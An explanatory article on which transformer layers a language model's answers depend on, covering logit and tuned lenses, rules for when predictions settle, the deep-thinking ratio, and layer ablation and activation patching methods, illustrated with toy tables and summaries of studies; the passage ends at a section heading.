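# Which layers of a language model are essential for a correct answer, and how layer ablation tests it

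## What do a transformer's layers do, and what would make one essential?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token in a text is (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one design but have different learned weights and run in a fixed order. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers; the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 36. Researchers can decode a provisional prediction partway up the stack, and the model's eventual answer often ranks first well before the last layer. Whether the model could do without the remaining layers depends on how a layer affects the prediction and on what "essential" means.

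Knowing which layers are essential has practical uses. To explain an output, researchers have to identify the parts of the model that produced it. To correct a fault, such as a factual error about a person or a city, they have to know where to intervene. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, 2026) cites studies in which particular internal modules played a decisive part in the recall of facts. One way engineers make models smaller and faster is depth pruning, which *BUDDY* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes as skipping whole layers to cut the delay before an answer. Depth pruning works only to the extent that the skipped layers were unnecessary.

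### From token to prediction

Take the prompt "The capital of Peru is". The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that training has fixed. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and a layer can change it only by adding to it. The term and the picture owe much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

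h_next = h + a + m

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. The attention part computes a, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP part (a small feed-forward network) computes m from h + a, working on each position separately. Each part works on a normalised copy of its input. The layer's contribution is a + m, which equals h_next − h.

After the last layer, three steps turn the stream at the final position (the token "is") into a prediction. The final normalisation divides the vector by its size, s, and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary, converts the result into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

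Since layers only add, the final stream equals the embedding h₀ plus the contributions c₁, c₂ and so on up to the last layer, c_L. Now compare two candidate answers, Lima and Cusco, and suppose that each is a single token. Subtract Cusco's column of the unembedding from Lima's, multiply in the learned factors, and call the result w. Lima's lead over Cusco, in logits, is

lead = (w·h₀ + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·c_L) / s

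Each product w·c measures how far one layer's contribution points towards Lima and away from Cusco. With s held at its value from the actual run, every layer has a number of its own, and the numbers add up to the lead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, fixed the scale for exactly this reason when they measured the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the sum on prompts that contain a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and then a new sentence to label. In two models the sum over components matched the model's own lead with a mean error of about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms; a lead of 2 nats makes the right label about seven times as probable as the wrong one.)

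Fixing s is harmless only for some purposes. Dividing every logit by the same positive number s can't change which of two tokens has the higher logit, but it can change the gap between them. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the final layer that write almost entirely in directions to which the unembedding barely responds. Their output lengthens the stream, which increases s and shrinks all the logits together, so the model becomes less confident but its top token rarely changes. A sum with s fixed attributes almost no effect to these neurons.

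*IG-Lens* (2026) points out that layers' contributions do not add up in probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear. With two candidates, increasing the right answer's logit lead from 0 to 2 raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but increasing the lead from 2 to 4 raises it only from 88% to 98%.

The habit of writing a network out as a sum is older than these models. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did it for residual networks, image classifiers whose blocks also add to their input. Two blocks f₁ and f₂ acting on an input y₀ give

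y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a residual network, a signal can pass through each block or around it, so a network of n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. Veit and his co-authors deleted the blocks of a trained 54-block network one at a time. Accuracy barely changed, apart from a modest loss at the blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, an older design, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. Every layer of VGG is essential, but only because the signal has no way around it. In a residual network, and so in a transformer, whether a given layer is essential is an open question.

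In the expansion, the first block's output appears both as a separate term and inside f₂, so deleting that block also changes the second block's input and perhaps its output.

### A model with four layers

The logic is easier to see without that complication. Imagine a transformer with four layers and two candidate answers. The embedding gives neither answer a lead. Each layer adds its own amount to the right answer's lead, and that amount stays the same when another layer is removed. The table shows two prompts.

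| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt A:** added to the lead | −1 | +3 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Lead after this layer | −1 | +2 | +3 | +2.5 |
| Final lead if this layer is deleted | +3.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +3 |
| **Prompt B:** added to the lead | +2 | +2 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Lead after this layer | +2 | +4 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Final lead if this layer is deleted | −0.5 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +1 |

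On prompt A, the right answer becomes the top prediction at layer 2 and stays there. Layer 2 is also the only layer whose deletion makes the model get the answer wrong. Tracking the prediction across layers and deleting layers therefore identify the same layer on this prompt, but the two methods can disagree on others.

In prompt B, the right answer leads from layer 1 onwards, so by any reasonable rule it has settled there, yet deleting layer 2 also loses it. Without the +2 from layer 2, the −3 from layer 3 would put the wrong answer ahead. Layer 2 looks superfluous because the right answer already leads before it, and it looks even more so in probabilities, where it only raises the right answer from 88% to 98%.

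In the table, an answer has settled at a layer if the running total is positive there and stays positive. A layer is essential if its own addition is larger than the final lead. Only the first condition depends on the layer's position in the stack. Whether a layer is essential still depends on all the other layers, because they help determine the final lead. For example, if layer 3 subtracted 1 on prompt B instead of 3, the final lead would be 3.5, and neither layer 1 nor layer 2 would be essential, although each would add the same amount as before.

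Parts of real models can also work against the right answer, as layer 3 does. On Gao and Gao's labelling prompts, the right label led by 0.68 nats on average in Qwen3-4B. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66 nats to that lead, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. Gao and Gao also identified 24 attention heads (the separate units within a layer's attention part) that push against the most recent label in the prompt. Disabling those heads raised the lead by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for disabling 24 random heads.

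The toy model assumes that the remaining layers behave the same after one is deleted, but McGrath and colleagues found that in real models they often partly compensate for the deletion. The table therefore shows that an answer can settle before an essential layer has acted, but not how often that happens.

### Four questions about one answer

Much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence on one of four questions as evidence on another. The questions are where the answer first becomes readable, which layers it depends on, which layers are enough to produce it, and which layers change only the model's confidence.

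Researchers measure the readability of the running total by decoding the stream after each layer with a tool called a lens, without deleting anything. The result is a depth, which is layer 2 for prompt A and layer 1 for prompt B.

Testing whether an answer depends on a layer requires an intervention. A layer is essential for an answer if ablating it (replacing its output with something uninformative, in one of several ways) turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A layer's direct contribution to the lead doesn't reliably show whether the layer is essential, because later layers may build on what it wrote. In Gao and Gao's model, for example, the attention heads that look up the matching labels, which they call readers, contribute little to the final score directly. Yet when Gao and Gao copied the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt that called for the other label into the original run,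 this reproduced about 60% of the difference between the two prompts. Only about a third of what those heads wrote went straight to the logits, and later attention heads and MLPs passed on the rest.

A layer is sufficient if it could produce the answer with the others removed. On prompt A, layer 2 alone is sufficient. On prompt B, layers 1 and 2 are each sufficient, though both are necessary when all four layers run. In the version of prompt B where layer 3 subtracts only 1, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. This kind of redundancy is the general reason a layer can be sufficient without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same separation between sufficiency and necessity for a simplified model. In that model, how well a component restores an answer when copied in and how much removing it harms the answer depend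 on different quantities, and neither sets a limit on the other.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured this difference using parts much smaller than layers. His main test model has twelve layers and 46,080 components, each a single MLP unit or a single channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, 53 components carried 90% of the net score, and removing the top 13 changed the answer. Eight were enough to reproduce the original answer with every other component at that position set to zero, while eight random ones failed on all 115 predictions. The eight are not a unique mechanism, because a search started from a different place usually found another sufficient set, and in a fifth of such pairs the two sets had no component in common.

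Whole layers show something similar. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for sequences of a model's layers, with some skipped or repeated, that would solve a mathematics problem. Of the problems that four models already solved, 71.9% had a working sequence shorter than the standard run. So did 34.0% of the problems the models had got wrong, which we would expect if some layers push the model away from the right answer, as layer 3 does on prompt B. Because the search checked each sequence against the known answer, it does not show whether anyone could have picked a working shorter sequence without knowing the answer.

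Some layers change only the model's confidence. Deleting layer 4 on prompt A raises the probability of the right answer from 92% to 95% and alters nothing else. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, describe what may be the same effect in phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions in the humanities. They decoded an answer after every layer. Accuracy started near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, began to climb at layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy kept changing, widening until about layer 28 and then narrowing until layer 31. The last five layers may therefore only adjust confidence, but the study didn't test this by deleting them, and prompt B shows that a prediction that has stopped changing is not a reliable guide to what a deletion will do.

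### One answer and the average

Level accuracy is also ambiguous because answers can change in opposite directions and offset each other. Suppose that, out of a hundred questions, deleting a layer makes ten correct answers wrong and eight wrong answers correct. Accuracy falls by only two points, so the layer would rank as nearly dispensable on a benchmark, even though it was essential for ten answers. The two-point drop may be what matters to an engineer choosing layers to prune, but explaining why the model gave one of those ten answers requires the result for that answer.

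A layer's importance can vary widely between inputs. Zhou and colleagues ranked the layers of Meta's Llama2-7B by how much skipping each one worsened the model's predictions of a passage of text. Layer 10 ranked 15th on average, but on individual passages it ranged from 0th, the first layer to remove, to 26th. Rankings also shifted within a passage, with layer 14 going from fairly important to unimportant and back as the context grew from 256 to 512 tokens. Nishikawa and colleagues similarly criticise interpretability research because averaging over prompts and layers can hide the fact that neighbouring tokens in a single run depend on different depths.

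## How can one tell at which layer an answer settles?

The table for the four-layer model listed the lead after every layer. In a real model, researchers have to decode the lead from the residual stream and choose a rule for when a decoded prediction is close enough to the final one to count as settled. The same token can settle halfway up the model or only in its last few layers, depending on the decoder and the rule.

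### Decoding an unfinished state

The usual decoder is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own final steps to the state h_l that leaves layer l:

p_l = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Here norm is the final normalisation, W is the unembedding, and p_l gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At the last layer, p_l is the model's output, and at an earlier layer it is the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing.

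*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the lens to GPT-2 on a sentence that begins "Hinton is a prominent figure in the field of". The correct next words after "figure" and "field" ("in" and "of") ranked first from an early layer onward, as their probability rose to nearly 100%. More often, the early predictions were plausible but wrong, and the correct word appeared around the middle layers.

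*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks first at layer 10, so a high rank at an intermediate layer does not show that the answer has settled. It adds that information the model relies on in later layers may never appear as a top-ranked token.

The logit lens is unreliable in early layers for another reason. Training fits the unembedding only to final states, whereas a state at layer 2 has to be usable by layer 3. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives positional information as an example. An early layer may store it in directions orthogonal to the unembedding, where it has no effect on the logits. The lens can then produce gibberish even when the stream holds much useful information.

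*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable the logit lens can be in early layers. Most of the top-ranked tokens there were outside the thousand most common tokens of English Wikipedia. This is probably because the less common group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a nearly arbitrary pick would usually come from it. The lens also gave common tokens far less probability than the model's final layer gives them on average.

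The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects for the mismatch by first translating the state:

p_l = softmax(W · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Each layer has its own matrix A_l and vector b_l, and the model itself stays unchanged. Training chooses A_l and b_l to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final distribution p_L and the decoded one:

KL(p_L ‖ p_l) = sum over tokens v of p_L(v) · log(p_L(v) / p_l(v))

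This is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the lens gives little probability to tokens that have high probability in the model's final output.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so some patterns in its predictions might come from that training rather than from the model. For example, its predictions at early layers are mostly very common tokens, which also dominate the training objective. To test whether the training causes this pattern, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, with the weight of the token "the" in the objective cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so the pattern probably comes from the model's internal states.

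A tuned lens can find an answer in a state before the model's own output steps could use it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares how well the tuned lens and the logit lens predict the best layer for steering Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The best layer is the one where adding a vector to the residual stream most raises the probability of a chosen answer. The logit lens picked that layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of question, and the tuned lens did so for one. On analogies, the tuned lens picked layer 21, where the added vector had only 8% of the effect it had at layer 24.

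A third decoder needs no training. In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) run the state after layer l through the model's last few layers before applying the unembedding. On Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens produced nothing meaningful before the final layer, but decoding through the last five layers produced phrases such as "i am not sure" from states in the middle layers. Because those five layers also transform the state, the result reflects their computation as well as what the state already contains.

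The choice of lens affects the exact depth at which a prediction seems to settle more than it affects the prediction's broad course. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found the same three phases in GPT-2 Small with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The accuracy of the top token rises by one or two percentage points per layer at first, then by five or six per layer at layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0). A distinct final phase follows.

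### When is a prediction close enough?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, define settling by the distance between the decoded distribution at each layer and the final one. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D_l = H((p_L + p_l)/2) − H(p_L)/2 − H(p_l)/2

H is the entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. With base-2 logarithms, D_l is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. A layer's distribution is close enough to the final layer's if D_l is at most a threshold g, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.5.

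Suppose the model's final output gives Lima a probability of 100% as the capital of Peru. D_l then depends only on the probability that layer l gives to Lima. It is 0.61 if Lima has 20%, 0.49 if it has 30%, and 0.31 if it has 50%. A layer can therefore meet that threshold while favoring a wrong answer, for example if it gives Lima 30% and Cusco 70%. It can also miss the threshold when Lima is the most probable answer, if Lima has 20% and the rest is spread over thousands of tokens.

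The settling depth follows in three steps. For each layer, take the running minimum M_l, the smallest divergence at any layer up to and including l. The settling depth c is the first layer at which M_l is at most g. The token counts as "deep-thinking" if c falls in the last part of the stack, from 85% of the layers on:

c ≥ 0.85 × L, rounded up

In the larger GPT-OSS model from OpenAI, which has 36 layers, that means layers 31 to 36.

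Chen and colleagues describe the running minimum as a way "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but it does not make the rule stricter. M_l reaches the threshold at exactly the layer where D_l first does, and it stays there even if D_l rises again. The rule records the first crossing and ignores what happens afterwards. Consider a token in a ten-layer model:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
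|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Running minimum | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The divergence first drops below 0.5 at layer 5, so the token settles there and does not count as deep. But the divergence rises above the threshold again at layer 6 and stays below it only from layer 9 onward. With ten layers, the deep part also begins at layer 9, so a rule that requires the divergence to stay low would classify the token as deep.

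Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, use that second rule with the same threshold and the same 85%, although they attribute the measure to Chen and colleagues. A token can never settle earlier under their version, so at least as many tokens count as deep. In three reasoning models, Yauw and colleagues found that the measure flags too many tokens to be informative by itself. They also apply the final normalisation before decoding, a step missing from Chen and colleagues' printed formula. Normalising changes how peaked a decoded distribution is, and hence its divergence, so depths from the two studies may not be comparable even for the same token.

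Another approach ignores probabilities and looks only at which token ranks first. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) defines the settling layer as the earliest layer at which the top token matches the final one and stays the same through every later layer. This definition requires the top token to persist but sets no minimum for its probability.

If the model ends up certain of its answer, the divergences in the table imply that the top-token rule would place the token at layer 9 at the latest, and possibly much earlier. They correspond to a probability for that answer of about 40% at layer 5, between 20% and 28% at layers 6 to 8, and about 80% at layer 9. An answer with 80% must be the top token, but one with 25% is the top token only if no other token has more, and the divergences don't show how the remaining probability is distributed.

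The gap between the layer where the correct token first ranks first and the layer from which it stays there can be informative. Kongmanee measured both layers on questions whose answer lay in one of several documents in the prompt. When that document was in the middle of a long prompt, the correct token reached first place about as early as it did otherwise, but it took many more layers to become final. Kongmanee concludes that some layers are more essential than others for the final answer. However, the study only decoded states and ablated nothing, so it shows where predictions changed, not which layers the correct answers depended on.

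### Do correct answers settle later?

Chen and colleagues wanted a better measure of a model's effort on a problem than the length of its response. They proposed the deep-thinking ratio, the share of a response's tokens that settle in the last part of the stack, and tested whether responses with a higher ratio are more often correct.

The test covered eight variants of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Six were OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The others were DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three sets of competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model produced 25 responses per question. For each of the 32 pairings of model variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted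 the responses by their ratio into five equal bins, computed the accuracy in each bin, and calculated the correlation between ratio and accuracy across the bins.

The ratio's mean correlation was 0.687. The best of four confidence measures was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. It averaged 0.605. Longer responses tended to be wrong more often, with a mean correlation of −0.594, so preferring short responses would do about as well as self-certainty. The ratio's correlation was negative in 2 of the 32 settings, both on AIME 2024: −0.192 for the smaller GPT-OSS model at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

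The ratio had a higher correlation than self-certainty in 20 of the 32 settings, but nearly all of the difference in their means comes from two settings in which self-certainty failed badly (DeepSeek-R1-70B on GPQA-Diamond and the smaller GPT-OSS at low effort on HMMT). Over the other 30, both measures have a mean correlation of 0.68. The ratio was not usually much better, but it may still be the safer choice because it failed less often.

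Binning also makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single responses, because averaging within a bin removes most of the variation between responses. Each bin can mix responses to different questions, so some of the correlation may reflect differences in how easy the questions were.

The result also depends on the details of the measure. On GPQA-Diamond, with the smaller GPT-OSS model at high effort, Chen and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The trend was clearly positive at the two higher values but flatter at 0.25. Moving the start of the deep part between 80% and 95% of the layers mattered less, and the choice of distance mattered most. For the larger GPT-OSS model at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the numerical instability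 of the KL divergence when early predictions are nearly flat. They may be right, but the finding that correct answers settle later still holds with one distance and fails with another.

The ratio can also help choose among answers. In a second experiment, the researchers drew 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote among them. With the larger GPT-OSS at medium effort, this scored 94.7% on AIME 2025 and 74.7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 92.7% and 73.8% for a vote among all 48. These gains are small, and selecting by self-certainty did better on GPQA-Diamond, with 76.0%. The larger benefit was that the method needed only about half as many generated tokens.

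That saving was possible because the first 50 tokens of a response were enough to estimate the ratio. On AIME 2025, ranking responses by the ratio over those tokens worked as well as using the whole response. But a model rarely reaches the answer to a competition problem within 50 tokens, so the ratio can hardly be measuring the depth at which the answer settles. It seems closer to a measure of how the model begins its response.

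Even the direction of the relationship between accuracy and the ratio depends on what one compares. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the larger GPT-OSS model, accuracy rose and the ratio fell. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens, each of which needs less revision in the late layers.

The researchers ran every layer as usual and never removed one to see whether a correct response would become wrong, so the link between late settling and accuracy is a correlation. Late layers might make responses more accurate, or accurate responses might happen to contain more tokens that settle late.

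### What settles early and what settles late

The layer at which a prediction settles depends heavily on the kind of token. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the corpus, such as "the", compared with about a third at the final layer. Little context is available that early in the model, so a very common token is the best guess.

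About 60 to 80% of these early top predictions had changed by the final layer. When the top token at layer 1 was outside the thousand most common, it changed nearly every time.

Word classes show the same pattern. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first did so near layer 20. Early layers may favour "the" almost regardless of context, in which case they will match the final prediction whenever it happens to be "the". An early crossing therefore doesn't show that the model has worked out that a determiner must come next. Because the first-crossing rule counts these accidental matches, the researchers also recorded the last time each token crossed into the top rank, and function words still came before content words.

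Answers to factual questions are a better test, because they are seldom among the most common tokens. When Pythia-6.9B gave a correct three-token answer, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict from earlier ones, as "City" is after "New York", for example. Correct single-token answers reached the top rank at about layer 15, much earlier than the first token of a three-token answer. This difference disappeared when the model gave a wrong answer, so it may depend on which facts a model has learned. Gupta and colleagues supplemented the lens with early-exit tests and, for multiple-choice questions, with activation patching.

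The tokens in a reasoning model's response vary in a similar way. In an answer by GPT-OSS-120B that Chen and colleagues plotted, words such as "and" and "is" converged in fairly shallow layers, while numbers after an equals sign and the letter of the chosen option converged only in deep ones. The number 13, part of the answer, settled earlier each time the model repeated it. Repetition therefore tends to lower a response's deep-thinking ratio, which might help explain why long, unsuccessful responses score low.

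Models also differ in how late their tokens settle. Hu used the top-token rule and the logit lens to measure the share of tokens that settle in the top quarter of the layers in six open-weight models. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. Llama-3.1-8B was the only one of the six without further training after pretraining, but the comparison is rough. It used nine prompts, and in one run of 2,048 tokens Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in a loop and produced only 45 distinct tokens, which are probably easy to predict.

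*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison between six pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. In all six pairs, the instruction-tuned model's decoded predictions stayed further from its final prediction until later in the stack. A sharper final distribution could widen this gap, so Zhou matched tokens on the confidence, entropy and winning margin of the final prediction. A gap in the late layers remained, at 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens. The instruction-tuned models' top token also changed more often after a given layer, a measure that doesn't use the final distribution.

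Zhou also replaced the MLPs in roughly the last 40% of an instruction-tuned model's layers with those of its pretrained counterpart. This reduced the late divergence by 0.51 nats on average, much more than the same swap in early or middle layers. In Gemma 3 4B, where the effect was largest, the swap lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 51.7% to 48.3%, but raised the score on a set of reasoning problems from 85.0% to 92.5%. The clearest change was in style. On prompts that called for the manner of an assistant, judges preferred the unaltered model in 94.7% of comparisons. At least in this model, much of the late revision had little to do with getting answers right.

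Lu and colleagues found that, for a given model and decoder, confidence in the predictions began to rise at nearly the same layer across datasets. They tested eight models on easy and hard tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, averaging confidence over the tokens of each response. When they decoded through one extra layer, confidence began to rise at about layer 10 in Llama3-8B and about layer 30 in Qwen2.5-3B, on both programming problems and logic puzzles.

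On hard tasks, confidence stayed low for longer after it had begun to climb. Lu and colleagues add up the shortfall from full confidence over these later layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the total was 1.78 on easy programming tasks and 3.05 on hard ones. Such differences are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the number of extra decoding layers for each model that maximized the gap between easy and hard tasks. With the plain logit lens, hard tasks still had the larger total in most cases, but the biggest difference was 1.1 instead of 2.0.

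## How is a layer ablated, and what does the result measure?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on a layer by ablating it, which means changing what the layer adds to the residual stream and letting the remaining layers run on the result. How much damage they find depends on what they substitute for the layer's contribution and how they score the outcome.

### What to put in the layer's place

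In a normal run, a layer turns the state h into h + c, where c is its contribution. An ablation replaces c with another vector r:

h_next = h + r

The simplest choice is r = 0, which sets the layer's output to zero. The state then reaches the next layer unchanged, so this is the same as skipping the layer. Skipping shows how the model behaves without the layer, which an engineer needs to know before pruning it.

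Zero is an arbitrary value, however. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation instead sets r to the layer's average contribution over a set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output on an input x into its average and a deviation from it:

c(x) = μ + δ(x)

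Zero ablation removes the layer's whole output, while mean ablation removes only δ(x), the part specific to the input, and keeps the layer's average output. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the layer's response to this particular input mattered.

Resample ablation sets r to the contribution that the same layer made on another prompt, drawn at random. This tests whether the layer's output must come from the current prompt. The replacement is a value the layer produces, but it carries information about the wrong input, and the result of a single draw can be misleading. McGrath and colleagues used draws from 15 other factual prompts. On average, the ablated layer's direct push towards the model's top answer fell to about zero, but the effect varied substantially between draws.

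The choice of ablation method can decide whether a layer counts as essential. On prompt A in the four-layer model, skipping layer 2 leaves the right answer with a lead of −0.5. If layer 2's mean contribution would add 1 to that lead, mean ablation would leave +0.5, and the model would still answer correctly. A resampled contribution that favours the wrong answer by 2 would leave −2.5.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It can delete information that the model needed, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that they never met in training. To isolate the deletion, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on the task:

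a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the ablated output and the original output

Gradient descent, starting from the mean, searches for a*, the constant replacement that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less, even a random one, because its damage is an average over constants that each do at least as much damage as a*. Any damage beyond this minimum comes from spoofing.

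Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task therefore came from something other than the loss of information about the prompt.

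Optimal ablation, too, can miss part of what a component contributes. Researchers fit the replacement constant to the task, so it can still supply anything the component adds on every prompt of the task, such as a general push towards names. Little damage under optimal ablation shows that the component's response to individual prompts mattered little, but the model might still fail if researchers deleted the component.

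### Smaller and larger cuts

Researchers can also ablate only one part of a layer. Zeroing the attention output stops the layer from bringing in information from other tokens, and zeroing the MLP output removes its processing of the information already at each position. The two effects may not add up to the effect of skipping the whole layer. In GPT-2, the MLP's input includes the attention output from the same layer, so removing that output also changes what the MLP computes. In the Pythia models, both parts take the same input, so removing the attention output doesn't change the MLP output in that layer.

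Li and Janson ablated only the attention in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. At the last token, they replaced the attention output of every layer after a given one with fitted constants and left the MLPs running. When that given layer was about layer 35 or later, the loss relative to the full model's output was below 0.01. Attention in the last dozen or so layers therefore adds almost no information needed for the prediction, although the MLPs in those layers may still do necessary work.

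McGrath and colleagues ablated layers only at the final token position. Skipping a layer at every position also removes the information it wrote at earlier tokens for later layers to use. On "The capital of Peru is", a layer might retrieve facts about the country at "Peru", and attention in a later layer might carry them to "is". Skipping the earlier layer only at "is" would then leave the answer intact, but skipping it at "Peru" would lose the answer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) describes zeroing heads at every position, so its results are not directly comparable with those of McGrath and colleagues.

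Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether their order matters while keeping both in the model. If layers 5 and 6 are swapped, layer 6 runs without layer 5's output, and layer 5 receives layer 6's output, which it never did in training. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia models with a million tokens of text. Swapping neighbours in the middle of the model did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that the middle layers depend only weakly on one another's output. Swapping the first two layers was catastrophic. Swapping the last two was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

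Removing a block of layers tests whether the model can do without all of them together, which can't be predicted from the results of removing each layer alone. On prompt B in the four-layer model, deleting layer 2 makes the model answer incorrectly, but deleting layers 2 and 3 leaves the right answer 2.5 ahead, because it also removes layer 3's push towards the wrong answer. In the version where layer 3 subtracts only 1, the model still answers correctly after deleting either layer 1 or layer 2, but not after deleting both.

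All these procedures measure a total effect, which is the change in the model's output when the outputs of later layers can change too. The products w·c in the sum for the lead measure direct effects, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is larger than the direct effect if later layers build on the deleted output, and smaller if they compensate for its loss.

### Patching between two prompts

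Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test whether a layer's output is necessary for the answer "Rome", researchers run the Colosseum prompt and replace that output with the one from the Louvre prompt. If "Rome" disappears, the original output was necessary. This test is resample ablation with a carefully chosen prompt instead of a random one. To test sufficiency, researchers run the Louvre prompt and insert the layer's output from the Colosseum prompt. If the answer changes to "Rome", that output is sufficient, given everything else in the Louvre run.

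Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch changes little besides information about the landmark. But a layer that only makes the answer a place name adds nearly the same thing on both prompts, so patching will miss it even if deleting it would make the answer wrong.

Corruption and restoration tests can give opposite results. Suppose a later layer needs the outputs of two earlier layers to produce "Rome". Corrupting either earlier layer loses the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either earlier layer is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one doesn't lose it.

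Sufficiency also doesn't show where the model computed the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already depends on the information the head copied. For the same reason, copying the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer always restores the answer, whichever layers produced it.

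Testing one layer at a time can also understate the combined effect of several layers. Li and Janson removed the subject from factual prompts given to GPT-2 XL, then restored attention outputs at the last token. Restoring the output of layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8% of the lost probability of the right answer, while restoring layers 30 to 34 together recovered 42.6%.

### Damage that has little to do with the answer

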